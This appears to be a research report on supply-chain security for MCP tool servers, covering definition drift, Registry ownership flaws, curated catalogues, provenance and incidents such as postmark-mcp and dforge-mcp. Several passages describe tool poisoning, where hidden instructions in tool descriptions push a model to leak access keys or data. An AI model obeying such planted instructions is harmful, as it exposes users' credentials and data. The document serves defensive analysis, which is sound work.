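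The Registry does not record tool definitions, so it cannot show how often they change. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) recovered definitions from old npm releases. They collected 9,273 versions of 515 servers and compared each server's first tools with its latest. Maintainers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. A review of only the first version would therefore be out of date for more than half of the tools it described.

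Most changes made after an approval are normal development, which makes a harmful edit harder to spot. One update that Liu and colleagues simulated added a note to the description of a train-ticket tool, explaining that another tool can look up station codes. Poisoned descriptions also contain instructions to use other tools, so a filter that rejected every such sentence would block useful documentation.

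Detecting that *something* has changed is much easier. A client can save a hash of the tool definitions at approval and compare it with a new hash at each connection. The July 2026 revision of the protocol (Model Context Protocol, 2026) recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order so that clients can store the list. This should also prevent false alarms when only the order has changed.

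A tool's behavior can change while its description stays the same, and a hash of the definitions will not detect this. In *ProbeID*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeatedly sent test requests to 59 tools on 16 published servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools stopped matching their recorded responses even though the version pins had not changed. Three of these changed after the same versions were reinstalled, which suggests that new dependencies were the cause.

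Their system, ProbeID, records a trusted tool's answers to a bank of test requests. It later sends the tool a secret random selection of those requests and refuses the tool if its answers differ too much from the recorded ones, ignoring details such as timestamps. The researchers tested these checks on an AI agent whose tools they had tampered with. The checks reduced the number of tasks with corrupted data from 15 of 16 to nine. The agent completed the same share of tasks with and without the checks, so a user watching only for failures would have missed the corruption.

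ProbeID would probably not have caught `postmark-mcp`, which gave the right answer but also did something extra. ProbeID is also awkward to use on tools that change things. Each test of `create_ticket` would create a ticket, so the team would need a test account on the tracker.

### How often Registry entries change

The Registry keeps old versions of each server's description, package names and web addresses. Kraishan compared them for the 8,900 servers with more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed at least one of the three, and 40.6% had silently changed their description or destination while keeping the same identifiers. The web addresses of 370 servers (4.2%) had moved to a different host. Among the servers that changed at all, the median time to the first change was 0 days.

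The silent drift is less serious than these figures suggest, because most of it consists of rewritten descriptions, which affected 36.4% of the servers. *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly* (Bharti, 2026) points out that the Registry limits each description to 100 characters. A description is therefore closer to a slogan than to documentation, and even correcting a typo in it counts as silent drift.

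The median of 0 days also has a mundane explanation. A maintainer publishes an entry, sees a mistake and fixes it the same afternoon. Kraishan infers that a review at installation typically describes a server that had already changed that day. That would be true only if people installed servers on the day they first appeared, but a developer may install one that has been in the Registry for six months.

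Bharti followed the same Registry for 89 days up to July 28, 2026, saving its contents up to six times a day. Three quarters of the entries never changed, and only 11.9% changed within 30 days. These results are closer to Kraishan's than they appear, because Kraishan's 51.1% leaves out servers with a single version. The 4,547 servers that make up the 51.1% are 21% of the whole Registry, close to the quarter of entries that changed in Bharti's data.

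The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of all changes, so the daily rate overstates how many servers change in a month. On a typical day, about 1.5% of entries changed. If those changes were spread randomly across servers, 36% of servers would change in a month. The actual figure is a third of that because the same servers keep changing.

New servers also change more often than older ones. Among those that Bharti could follow for at least ten weeks, the rate fell from 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 6.9 in the tenth. A team that can wait two months before adopting a new server will probably have fewer changes to review.

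The 370 moves to another host deserve more attention than the rewritten slogans, though Kraishan expects most of them to be routine, such as a maintainer switching hosting companies. The Registry cannot distinguish such a move from a takeover. A client that looks the server up by name may start sending tokens to the new host without asking the user. A client with the address in its configuration will keep contacting the old host, which is a problem if the maintainer gives up the domain and a stranger registers it. Kraishan recommends that clients record the approved host and ask for consent again when it changes.

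In Kraishan's scan, servers with silent drift had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding. This correlation does not show that a server became less safe when its description changed. Kraishan guesses that careless maintenance causes both the drift and the findings.

Many hosted servers stop working, which users at least notice. Liu and colleagues tested servers on the Smithery marketplace every week and found that the share that responded properly fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in 12 weeks.

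### What freezing a server costs

Corelight stopped the drift on five servers in its lab. The team pinned each server to a specific commit, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks and launched the installed program directly instead of through `uvx`. Over the next two weeks, the assistants started these servers 457 times, and every list of installed packages matched the one from the first day. Five servers are a small sample, but the result is to be expected because nothing in this setup downloads a package at launch.

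Freezing a server also stops security fixes from arriving. When the team froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions `uvx` would have fetched that day, and some of those packages were important for security. A server can therefore be out of date when it is frozen and become more so every week.

*Pinning Is Futile* (2025), a study of npm packages, concludes that pinning only a project's direct dependencies fails at one of its main goals, protecting against malicious updates, and leaves developers to manage outdated, vulnerable and conflicting packages. Corelight's 15 sets of dependencies show how partial pinning can fail, because everything below the pinned layer could still change. A complete lock file solves that problem but adds to the maintenance, because somebody has to decide when to update every package.

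Software can do part of this work. Lagermann checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected one the next morning. A lock file makes such checks possible for a tool server because it lists the exact packages an ordinary dependency scanner needs to check, which a line in a configuration file does not. People still have to approve the updates. If each of 40 servers needed one update a month and each update took ten minutes to approve, approvals would take 80 hours a year, more than double the earlier estimate of 36.

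A team can also wait a few days before accepting any release that does not fix a serious flaw. Even a one-day delay would have avoided the malicious LiteLLM release. A seven-day delay might not have been enough for `postmark-mcp`, because the team could have installed version 1.0.16 on September 24, one day before Koi's report, unless the developer had already deleted it. Waiting helps only if somebody else examines the release first, and nobody might do that for a server with one star. Waiting also gives attackers more time to exploit a flaw that the new release fixes without announcement.

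### Compared with a yearly supplier review

The ticketing company sent a new audit report each spring and gave 30 days' notice before changing its tools. A team that reviewed the volunteer's server on the same yearly schedule would discover the average change six months late, assuming changes are spread evenly over the year. `postmark-mcp` went from its first upload to public exposure in ten days. At the rate Corelight measured, a server would run with about 150 different sets of dependencies between yearly reviews.

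More frequent reviews would have limited benefit. Even a team that reviewed its servers every Monday would probably have missed the malicious LiteLLM release, which was available for 46 minutes on a Tuesday. Until a malicious release is widely known, only a control that prevents new code from running can stop it.

ISO 27001 and SP 800-161 both allow organisations to review suppliers more than once a year. A notice from a commercial supplier can prompt an extra review. A volunteer will not send such a notice, but the team can review a server when its hash changes.

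Bharti reaches a similar conclusion about Registry descriptions, recommending a new check whenever a description's hash changes and a periodic sweep of the whole catalogue. Bharti also tested a way to save effort, rechecking only the servers that had changed most in the past. Rechecking 5% of servers this way caught only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions later changed, because few of them had any earlier changes to go by. The method also could not rank servers that had not yet appeared.

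Bharti studied only the text in the Registry, but the same approach suits the other parts of a server. An approval could record the server's version, its web address and the hashes of its lock file and tool definitions, and lapse when any of these changes. A script could check all 40 servers against these records every night and pass only the differences to a person. For a hosted server, the team can record the tool definitions and the address but not the code, which the operator can replace at any time without changing either.

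## Open registries and curated catalogues

Organisations that run the same tool servers could save much of the review work if one operator checked each server and shared the result. The maintainers of the MCP Registry, the official list of servers, built it mainly to establish who published each entry, and they leave checking the code to others.

### What happens when somebody publishes a server

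To list the ticket server, the volunteer would write the entry in `server.json` and submit it with a command-line tool.

The Registry first checks that the publisher may use the name. According to the Model Context Protocol documentation, the login method determines which names are available. Someone who logs in with the GitHub account `alice` can only publish servers whose names start with `io.github.alice/`. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name. Ordinary membership used to be enough, so any member could have overwritten the organisation's entries.

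A company can use its web domain instead. It creates a pair of cryptographic keys, puts the public key in its domain's DNS records or in a file on its website, and signs the login with the private key. If the signature matches, the company can publish servers under names that start with its domain in reverse, such as `com.example/`.

The Registry then checks the package for a matching server name. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires the name to be in an `mcpName` field for an npm package, in the README for a PyPI package, and in a label for a container image. Only someone who can release the package can add the name, so a stranger cannot list the volunteer's package under a different one.

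This protection does not extend to MCPB files, ready-made bundles that publishers host on GitHub or GitLab. The bundle's address only has to contain the letters "mcp". The publisher also supplies a hash of the file. The Registry does not check the hash, but clients do before installation, so they can detect whether somebody has replaced the file since publication. An entry could still point to someone else's bundle.

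These checks would have helped a careful buyer assess `postmark-mcp`. Its developer controlled the npm package and could have listed it under a personal GitHub name, but not under Postmark's domain. The buyer would still have had to look at the start of the listed name and know what it meant.

A domain check also proves only who controls the domain at the time. If a company lets its domain expire, a stranger can register it, pass the check and publish a new version under the old name. Old keys pose a similar but smaller risk, because the Registry accepts any valid key in the domain's records. A former employee who kept a private key can publish until somebody deletes the matching record.

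### What the Registry leaves to others

The Registry does not scan code. According to Model Context Protocol, it leaves scanning to package registries such as npm and to the marketplaces and catalogues that copy its entries. The working group that designed the Registry decided this early on. In *MCP Community Begins Work on Official MCP Metaregistry*, Gooding (2025) quotes Tadas Antanavicius, one of the group's leads, as saying that code scanning and defences against tool poisoning would wait until after the first version.

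Moderation is equally limited. The maintainers remove illegal content, malware, spam and servers that do not work. They leave in place servers that have bugs or security vulnerabilities. Anyone can report an entry, but the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy states that "consumers should assume minimal-to-no moderation."

When the maintainers remove a server, they normally change its status to "deleted" and leave the rest of the entry readable. A marketplace that copied the entry has to notice the new status and act on it. A developer who has already installed the package still has it, and this process does not notify them of the removal.

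The policy is realistic given how few people run the Registry. Model Context Protocol's *Registry Charter* lists four active members from four companies, who meet for half an hour a week. Reviewing every server and its later versions would take about 80 people. The charter also rules out ranking servers or choosing between them for users.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Terms of Service* (2025), the Registry comes "as is", without a warranty, and users should evaluate each server themselves. The official list therefore does not replace an organisation's own assessment.

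The Registry is also unfinished. It launched as a preview in September 2025 (Model Context Protocol, 2025) and was still in preview in late November 2026, with a warning that its data might be reset. The April 2026 charter gives no date for general availability. An organisation that relies on an entry should keep its own copy.

None of this makes the Registry badly designed, because its maintainers intend it as a source of data for marketplaces and advise client makers to connect to those instead. But the word "official" suggests approval, and each party can reasonably expect another to check the servers. npm does scan packages, but its scans did not stop the malicious `postmark-mcp` package.

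### Flaws in the ownership checks

GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* (2026) lists four flaws in the Registry's software. Two weakened its proof of ownership, which is the only thing the Registry is meant to provide.

The Registry checks a container image's label by fetching data from Docker Hub or a similar store, and these stores limit how many requests they accept. When the Registry reached the limit, it skipped the check and accepted the entry, according to NVD's *CVE-2026-45781 Detail* (2026). For every other type of package, a failed request stopped publication. The developers made this exception on purpose. GCVE's *GHSA-2V5F-5R6W-P67R* (2026) reproduces a code comment explaining that they put user experience ahead of strict validation at busy times.

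An attacker could trigger the limit deliberately, then link an entry under their own name to somebody else's image. But they could not alter the image, so a user who installed it would get the real owner's software. The attacker would mainly gain credibility from a well-known name. The person who reported the flaw rated it medium severity, and the maintainers lowered this to low because the image stayed the same. Ordinary traffic could also trigger the limit, so some legitimate entries probably went in unchecked. Version 1.7.9 of the Registry's software fixed the flaw in May 2026.

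The other flaw could let an attacker publish under a victim's name. Some projects publish through GitHub Actions, GitHub's automation service, which issues a short-lived login token. Each token should name the only service that may accept it. OSV's *GHSA-95c3-6vvw-4mrq* (2026) explains that the publishing tool requested a token marked `mcp-registry` for every registry it contacted, and that every registry running the same software accepted tokens with that mark.

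If the volunteer had tried out a registry run by a dishonest stranger, the stranger could have used the volunteer's token, before it expired, to publish a new version of the ticket server on the official Registry. That is worse than borrowing a container image, because the entry would carry the volunteer's own name. OSV nevertheless rates the flaw's severity as low, at 2.1 out of 10. The attack required the victim to publish to another registry first, which few maintainers have a reason to do. Version 1.7.6 fixed the flaw, also in May.

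The Registry is now stricter in at least one way, which makes publishing less convenient for some publishers. GitHub's usual login does not show who owns an organisation, so the Registry does not let anyone use it to publish under an organisation's name. Until somebody fixes this, companies have to use GitHub Actions or a specially configured access token.

### Kraishan's proposals for the Registry

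Better identity checks would not tell a user that a server has changed. Kraishan points out that attackers exploited a similar weakness in older package registries, where the content behind a stable name could change. Those registries responded with versions that nobody can alter, signed provenance and notices about withdrawn releases. Kraishan wants the MCP Registry to take a similar approach, starting with a record of each version's tool definitions.

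The publisher would probably have to supply these definitions, and a dishonest publisher could supply harmless ones. But a client could compare them with those the server returns and refuse to continue if they differ. An attacker would then have to put the poisoned text in the public record, where anyone could scan it without running the server. The comparison would have to allow some differences, since a server may offer fewer tools to a user with fewer permissions.

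The Registry would also mark a move to another host as a breaking change, so that clients know when to ask for fresh consent. Kraishan counted 441 such moves in about a year, or 0.02 for each server in the Registry, so an organisation with 40 average servers would see roughly one request a year. People might read a request that rare. This measure would not help if an attacker took over the existing host or bought its expired domain.

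Finally, the Registry would publish the differences between versions in machine-readable form, so that a client could alert the user to a change instead of silently following it. Rewritten descriptions alone would produce about nine alerts a year for the same 40 servers. Most would be trivial, so a client should probably show them less prominently than alerts about a change of host.

The charter's list of current work includes none of these changes. The closest item is an effort to align `server.json` with Server Cards, a separate format for describing servers. Operators of other lists can act before the Registry does. PolicyLayer, a vendor in this market, says its own list records every server's tools and notes when one appears or disappears. It checks npm for new versions every ten minutes.

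### One review for many users

The Registry's interface makes it fairly easy to build a stricter list from it. An operator can copy the entries, drop the ones it does not trust and add information such as the date and result of a security scan. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Aggregators* calls the result a subregistry if it offers the same interface as the original. With that shared interface, a client that can read the official list can also read the stricter one.

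Sharing reviews could save organisations a lot of time. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* counted 487 servers in Anthropic's directory. If a first review takes four hours and each later version takes one, reviewing a catalogue of that size would take about 3,100 hours a year, or roughly two full-time reviewers' work. If 540 organisations relied on the results, each organisation's share would be under six hours, compared with 254 hours to review 40 servers on its own.

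That calculation assumes that the reviewers can read the code, which is often impossible for a hosted server. It also leaves out the decision whether to give the server access to the buyer's data, which no outside operator can make. A catalogue's operator can establish that the ticket server works as described, but only the buyer knows that the buyer's tickets contain customers' names and descriptions of unfixed faults.

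### What real catalogues check

Curated catalogues differ a good deal in what they do before and after listing a server. The table includes the MCP Registry for comparison.

| List | Before listing | Who builds the program | After listing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP Registry | Checks the publisher's name and, for most packages, a matching mark | The maintainer | Acts on reports; removes malware and spam |
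| Docker | Runs automated tests; a reviewer looks at the submission | Docker or the maintainer | An AI agent reviews incoming changes |
| Anthropic | Runs automated checks, with a closer review for some servers | The developer, who often hosts it too | Conducts further reviews, but tools can change in between |
| Internal catalogue | Applies the organisation's own criteria | The maintainer, or the organisation from reviewed source | Follows the organisation's own schedule |

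Docker, which makes software for running programs in containers, delivers each server in its catalogue as a container image. When it opened the catalogue to outside submissions, Docker explained that it builds the images in one tier itself, while maintainers build those in the other tier through a process Docker does not control.

A maintainer who builds the image could add code that is not in the public repository. When Docker builds the image, it records the exact commit it used, so a reviewer can read the source that went into it. An image built by a maintainer offers less assurance, although the container still limits which files the server can reach.

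For servers from other trusted sources, such as GitHub and HashiCorp, Docker builds the code in a temporary environment, tests that it starts and works, and confirms that it can list its tools. `postmark-mcp` would have passed these tests, since it did everything an email server should do. Docker's AI review of changes is more likely to catch that kind of attack, because a comparison of versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have shown little except the new line with the developer's address.

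Anthropic's rules for the servers in its directory, which it calls connectors, focus more on the text that the model reads. Under Anthropic's (2026) policy, a tool's description must match what the tool does and must not contain hidden or encoded instructions. A server also may not fetch instructions for the model from elsewhere, or push the model to use other software that the user did not request. The addition tool with the hidden request for access keys would break several of these rules.

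A developer who wants a listing must also provide contact details, a support channel, documentation and a test account with sample data, plus a privacy policy if the server collects user data or connects to a remote service. This is a short version of the supplier questionnaire. Anthropic is more likely to get answers than a single company is because it can offer the developer an audience. An unpaid maintainer might reasonably ignore 540 separate questionnaires and still complete one for the directory.

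Anthropic's *Connectors directory* separates Verified connectors, which Anthropic has reviewed, from Community connectors, which have only passed automated checks. Anthropic tells users that even verification "isn't a security audit" and that the developer can change the tools afterwards.

A listing also includes little information about who else receives the data. PromptArmor found that 189 of the 487 connectors, or 39%, appear to call a second AI service to answer a request. This may be legitimate, but an organisation that has assessed Anthropic and the connector's developer may not know that another AI company is involved. Under both ISO 27001 and SP 800-161, the organisation should also consider its suppliers' suppliers.

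Stacklok, a software company with an employee who helps lead the Registry working group, runs a catalogue with very different criteria. Its *Registry criteria* requires servers to be fully open source, with no exceptions. Stacklok also looks for pinned dependencies, a software bill of materials (SBOM) and evidence of where the package came from.

Under these criteria, a volunteer's server and the ticketing company's own server for the same ticket tracker could end up in different catalogues. The volunteer's server is open source and could qualify for Stacklok's catalogue. Anthropic's directory would exclude it, because Anthropic requires developers to own or control every web service their software connects to, and the volunteer does not control the tracker. The company's server would meet that requirement, but Stacklok would have to refuse it if its code is closed. A server may therefore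 be missing from a catalogue because of the operator's rules rather than a fault in the server.

### Building an internal catalogue

An organisation can use other people's reviews and still make the final decision by running its own catalogue. Docker's *Your Org, Your Tools* shows how to export Docker's catalogue as a text file, copy it and edit the copy. The organisation can delete the servers it does not want and add its private ones, which the MCP Registry does not accept.

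An internal entry can also include details that a public one cannot, such as which team may use the ticket server and whether the server's token may delete tickets. The entry can point to the reviewed copy in an internal package repository of the kind NIST recommends.

Somebody has to keep the catalogue current, and the gateway company Zuplo sells a product that reduces this work. A gateway relays traffic between clients and servers, so it already has a list of the servers it can reach. *An MCP Server Registry Built Into Your Gateway* (nate, 2026) describes how Zuplo's product turns that list into a catalogue with the standard interface. If an administrator removes a server's route, the server disappears from the catalogue and clients can no longer reach it through the gateway.

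Removing a server at the gateway is much stronger than removing it from a public catalogue, because when Docker or Anthropic drops a server, a developer may still have a copy or a direct connection. The gateway loses this advantage if employees can bypass it, so the organisation also needs network rules or managed client settings.

Anyone who can reach Zuplo's catalogue can read it without logging in, though they must log in to use the servers. A description such as "billing database, full access" would therefore help an intruder choose a target.

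### Removal and liability

The operator of a public catalogue promises its users very little. Under its directory terms, Anthropic may remove a server at any time for any reason and has no duty to monitor listed servers. The developer agrees to cover claims against Anthropic that arise from the software. If a listed server leaked the ticket tracker's data, this clause would protect Anthropic, but the organisation would still have to pursue the developer under whatever terms they had.

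The same terms do usefully require the developer to have a way to receive vulnerability reports and to investigate them with reasonable care. The developer owes this duty to Anthropic, not to users, but Anthropic can enforce it by threatening to remove the listing. An organisation that finds a flaw in a listed server should therefore tell the directory's operator as well as the developer.

### Evidence of weak vetting

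OX Security, which reported the dispute over local servers, later examined 15,465 servers on five public lists. Grouping them by address left 5,095 distinct hostnames. Its article, *Welcome to the Jungle* (The Hacker News, 2026), concludes that the marketplaces had "no guardrails and no review".

About 2.3% of the hostnames no longer worked. Six belonged to expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the new owner would receive requests from any client that still had the address. About 23 others (0.45%) probably pointed to personal computers. OX also found that 15.6% were outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia.

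These figures describe where the servers run, so they are only indirect evidence of how the marketplaces review them. The expired domains are the strongest evidence, because even a simple automated check would have found them. Location is weaker evidence, because a company in Germany might prefer a server in Frankfurt to one in Virginia. To measure vetting directly, a researcher could submit harmless servers that break each marketplace's rules and count how many are accepted. "No review" is too broad a description of the whole market, given what Docker and Anthropic do.

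The best-known case of malware in an open marketplace involves skills, not tool servers. In February 2026, Koi reported 341 malicious skills among the 2,857 on ClawHub, a marketplace for the OpenClaw agent. That is 12%, a far higher rate than any study has found for tool servers. But nearly all of the 341 appeared to come from one campaign, so the figure mostly shows how much a single attacker can upload when nobody checks the uploads.

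Skills can also do harm in a different way from tool servers, so the 12% cannot serve as an estimate for MCP marketplaces. Many of the malicious skills told the user to install an extra program first, and that program was the malware. The entry requirements are more comparable, since ClawHub asked publishers for a GitHub account at least a week old and the MCP Registry accepts anyone with a GitHub account. This does little to stop an attacker, who can create another account for free.

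### The costs of curation

Carefully curated catalogues are small. Anthropic's has 487 connectors, about 2% of the number of servers in the MCP Registry. A small catalogue can still cover most installations, because most are of a few popular servers. But developers also want obscure ones. If the catalogue has nothing for a team's unusual database, someone may install a server from GitHub without asking, and the organisation will then know less about that server than if it had a quick approval process of its own.

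Review also takes time, and Anthropic's *Partnership FAQ* says that the wait depends on the queue. A delay of a few weeks is mostly an inconvenience for a new server, but a catalogue operator needs a faster route for updates that fix serious flaws. Attackers will try to pass off malicious updates as such fixes.

The operator also gains power over what people can use. Anthropic normally refuses servers that move money or generate video, whatever their quality. Such rules may be sensible for a directory that serves the general public, but a bank's payments team would need another source. An operator could also favour its partners or exclude a competitor. Several competing catalogues reduce this risk, but they repeat some of the reviews.

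The most serious drawback is that one operator's mistake can affect every user at once. The marketplace Smithery came close to this in 2025. Developers gave Smithery their source code, and Smithery built and ran it. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked credentials, found that a developer could change a setting in the build file to read files from Smithery's own build machine. One file contained a credential for the hosting provider that gave far more access than the build needed.

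An attacker with that credential could have run code on more than 3,000 hosted servers and collected the keys that users sent to them. Users could not have prevented this by choosing servers carefully, nor could maintainers have prevented it by writing them well. GitGuardian reported the flaw in June 2025, Smithery fixed it within days, and neither found signs that anyone had exploited it.

A catalogue that only lists servers could not have failed in quite this way, because it does not hold users' keys. A catalogue that builds packages has a related weakness, since an attacker who controls the build can alter every package it produces. Organisations that keep reviewed copies would be safe until their next update, but users of a hosted service have no such copy. They would have to replace every key they had sent to the service, and could do so quickly only if their inventory recorded which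 servers the operator hosts.

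## Attestation: signed evidence about software

People who use a catalogue have to take the operator's word for what a reviewer checked and how a package was built. Attestations, which are signed statements about a piece of software, let them check some of this themselves. Stacklok's *From unknown to verified* divides an attestation into a subject, which identifies the software, and a predicate, which is the claim about it.

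The subject usually includes the package's hash. Suppose somebody uses a private key to sign a statement about version 1.4.0 of the volunteer's ticket server. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the statement and that it refers to the exact file they downloaded, but not that the statement is true.

### Four claims that people sign

| Claim | Who signs | What a user can check | What stays unproven |
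|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier follows secure practices | The supplier | That the company made the statement | Whether staff follow the practices, and whether this product is safe |
| This package came from this source and build | The build service | The package's hash, repository, commit and build script | Whether the source code is honest or free of flaws |
| The package contains these components | The maintainer, or whoever made the list | Whether any listed version has a known flaw | Whether the list is complete, and flaws nobody has reported |
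| A reviewer found these results | The reviewer | Who reviewed which version, and what they reported | Whether the reviewer was competent, and anything they did not examine |

A label such as "signed" or "verified" rarely makes clear which claim it refers to. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have published the malicious version 1.0.16 with accurate provenance, because the code was the developer's own. The component list would probably have matched the one for version 1.0.15, since blind-copying an email needs no new library. Only a review of the new code could have revealed the extra recipient.

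In *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) built a validly signed tool that correctly extracted text from documents but also hid data from earlier requests inside later ones. The signature proved who had published the tool, but not what the tool did with the data.

### A supplier's statement about its own practices

Until January 2026, US federal agencies had to obtain a signed statement from a company before using its software. In it, the company declared that it followed certain secure development practices, which the government had taken from NIST guidance. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) introduced the requirement in September 2022, and the White House approved a standard form for the statement, called the "Common Form," in March 2024, according to MeriTalk.

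OMB withdrew the requirement on January 23, 2026, in memorandum M-26-05. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes the memorandum's criticism of "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". The form still exists, but agencies can now choose whether to use it and whether to request a software bill of materials (SBOM) (Morrison Foerster, 2026). OMB wants each agency to set requirements that suit its own risks. According to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026), many in the industry expected a change because the administration had already dropped a plan to write the form into federal procurement rules.

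Lipner, the executive director of the software security group SAFECode, did not find the form especially burdensome. SAFECode's main objection was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. A company with a mature security programme could sign it with little extra work, but a careless company could also sign it, at some legal risk, and an agency that received only the form could not tell them apart. If each agency set its own requirements, it might get better evidence, but a supplier with ten government customers could face ten different requests.

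The old rule applied to companies that sold software to the government, so it would not have helped an agency assess a volunteer's free server. Build provenance suits volunteers better because, once a maintainer has set it up, the build service produces it with every release and nobody has to complete a questionnaire.

### How build provenance works

In the past, a volunteer who published on npm usually needed a long-lived access token. Anyone who stole the token could publish a new version from any computer. Trusted publishing removes the need for this token. The volunteer instead tells npm which GitHub repository and workflow file (a script that GitHub Actions runs to build and release the code) may publish the package. PyPI also offers trusted publishing.

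A release with provenance then works as follows:

1. The volunteer marks a commit as version 1.4.0, which starts the workflow. GitHub Actions builds the package and computes its hash.
2. GitHub issues the running job a signed identity token, which contains the names of the repository, the workflow file, and the branch or tag.
3. The job creates a temporary key pair and sends the public key and the token to Sigstore, a public signing service. Sigstore checks the token and returns a short-lived certificate that links the key to the workflow's identity.
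4. The job signs a statement that contains the package's hash and the source commit. Sigstore records the signature in a public log, so anyone can later see what the workflow signed and when.
5. npm checks the job's identity against the volunteer's settings and issues a publishing credential that expires within minutes. The job uses it to upload the package.

The volunteer never has to store a signing key or a publishing token. On npm, provenance became generally available in October 2023 and trusted publishing in July 2025, according to SecureWorld's *We Spent 15 Years Securing the Supply Chain*.

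A user's software can confirm automatically that the hash matches and that the certificate is genuine. It also needs a record of which repository the server should come from. Otherwise, an attacker could copy the ticket server, publish it under a similar name and supply valid provenance from their own repository. Stacklok's ToolHive, a program for running tool servers in containers, gets the expected values from Stacklok's catalogue. For GitHub's official server, these values include the repository's address, the workflow file and the organisation that issued the certificate.

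Comparing too much of the identity causes false alarms. The certificate contains the name of the branch or tag, and many projects create a new tag for every release. In *A Difference Without a Distinction*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested a rule that raised an alert whenever any part of the identity changed, and 125 of 165 packages triggered it at least once. Ignoring the branch and tag reduced this to 23. Santos-Grueiro suggests requiring the same repository and workflow file and accepting any tag, but still checking the branch for projects that release from branches.

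Even the right repository name can be misleading, because names can be reused. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how npm recorded a trusted repository by name and ignored the permanent numeric ID that GitHub also provides. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename and publish new versions of the package. Those versions would have valid provenance containing the old name, so a user checking for that name would see a match.

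The security company Bloom found more than 1,500 npm packages exposed this way. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw. In October 2026, GitHub announced that the first successful release would tie a package's settings to the repository's permanent identity, and that unused settings would expire after 48 hours. GitHub did not make clear whether this also protects packages published before the change.

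### What SLSA levels and rebuilds add

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge a package's provenance, the record of how it was built. At Build Level 1, a package has this record. At Level 2, a hosted build service signs it. At Level 3, the service also isolates builds from each other and keeps its signing keys away from the code it is building. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) still describes a Level 4 from an older version of SLSA, which required two people to review changes, but the current build levels stop at three.

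In May 2026, attackers released malicious versions of TanStack's JavaScript packages with valid Level 3 provenance. According to The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026), they tampered with files that GitHub Actions had saved for later builds, then took an identity token from the build machine's memory. They published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages without stealing an npm token. They did not need to forge the provenance because they could run their own code inside the real build.

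Anyone who doubts a build can try to rebuild the package from the recorded commit and compare the result with the published file. In *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026) attempted this automatically for 34,005 packages, counting a match even if harmless details such as timestamps differed. About 53% of the sampled npm packages with provenance matched, compared with about 27% of those without it.

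Most of this difference came from how the projects build their software. For the same npm packages, rebuilding with the provenance information raised the share of matches by only 1.5 percentage points over rebuilding without it. Many mismatches had innocent causes, such as a newer version of a build tool. In some cases the provenance pointed to the wrong commit because the workflow had edited the code before publishing it. A failed rebuild is therefore a reason to look more closely, but weak evidence of tampering.

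### How many tool servers have provenance

Nobody appears to have counted how many tool servers publish provenance. Kraishan describes signing and provenance as largely absent from the MCP ecosystem but gives no figure. Solarin and colleagues studied npm, PyPI and two other package registries and found that only 2.0% to 6.6% of packages, depending on the registry, had attestations for their latest release.

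Santos-Grueiro's figures for npm are much higher, at 51.4% of popular packages and 25.9% of randomly chosen ones. But that sample includes only packages with at least four releases in about two and a half years, and most servers in the MCP Registry have published only one version. The lower range is therefore probably a better guide to little-used servers. At the lower rates, an organisation that picked 40 servers at random would find provenance for one to three. Newer projects may have provenance somewhat more often, since trusted publishing is now easier to set up.

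There is no good count of clients that check provenance either. npm has a separate command, `npm audit signatures`, for checking the packages installed in a project, but a server that `npx` downloads into its cache is not part of a project. ToolHive checks servers from its own catalogue when it starts them, but by default it only warns the user if the check fails. Bernstein's *MCP server signing and supply-chain scan* describes an open-source tool that can detect whether somebody has altered a signed server. The tool's developers have postponed the Sigstore check that would help establish who published the server.

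The package manager pnpm, an alternative to npm, gives some idea of how disruptive stricter checking would be. Since November 2025, pnpm users have been able to turn on a policy that blocks a release with weaker evidence than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro found 4,516 public repositories that had turned it on. In tests, the policy blocked the latest version of 1.6% of popular packages and 7.6% of recently updated ones. A single security fix, which a maintainer had published by hand without provenance, caused 14 of the 16 failures among the popular packages.

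The policy can detect an attack only if the package had already published such evidence. This was true of 17.5% of the 1,654 attacked npm packages that Santos-Grueiro examined, and two large campaigns accounted for about half of those. An organisation that instead required provenance for every tool server would reject most honest volunteers along with the attackers.

### The attack on dforge-mcp

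In September 2026, an attacker released malware with valid provenance in the tool server `@dforge-core/dforge-mcp`. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the security company CloudSEK found that somebody had used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on September 9. The attacker could push code to the project's main branch. CloudSEK could not establish how the attacker got this access, but suspects malware on a developer's computer.

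The attacker changed three lines of the release workflow so any push to the main branch would start it. Fourteen minutes later, they rewrote the workflow so it could publish without anyone present. Their first release, 0.2.20, was faulty and broke installation. The next, 0.2.21, contained the malware and remained the latest version for 35 minutes and 38 seconds.

The malicious code was one line in a 99-kilobyte file. It ran when a client launched the server and eventually gave the attacker remote control of the computer. Anyone who installed version 0.2.21 but never started it was unaffected. A scanner that monitored only the installation would have missed the code.

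The basic provenance checks would all have passed. The hash matched, the certificate was genuine, and the package came from the project's own repository and release process. `npm audit signatures` would have reported no problem, and pnpm's policy would have flagged the package only if an earlier release had carried stronger evidence. Santos-Grueiro counted 119 other malicious versions that attackers had published through a project's own trusted publisher, and pnpm's policy flagged none of them.

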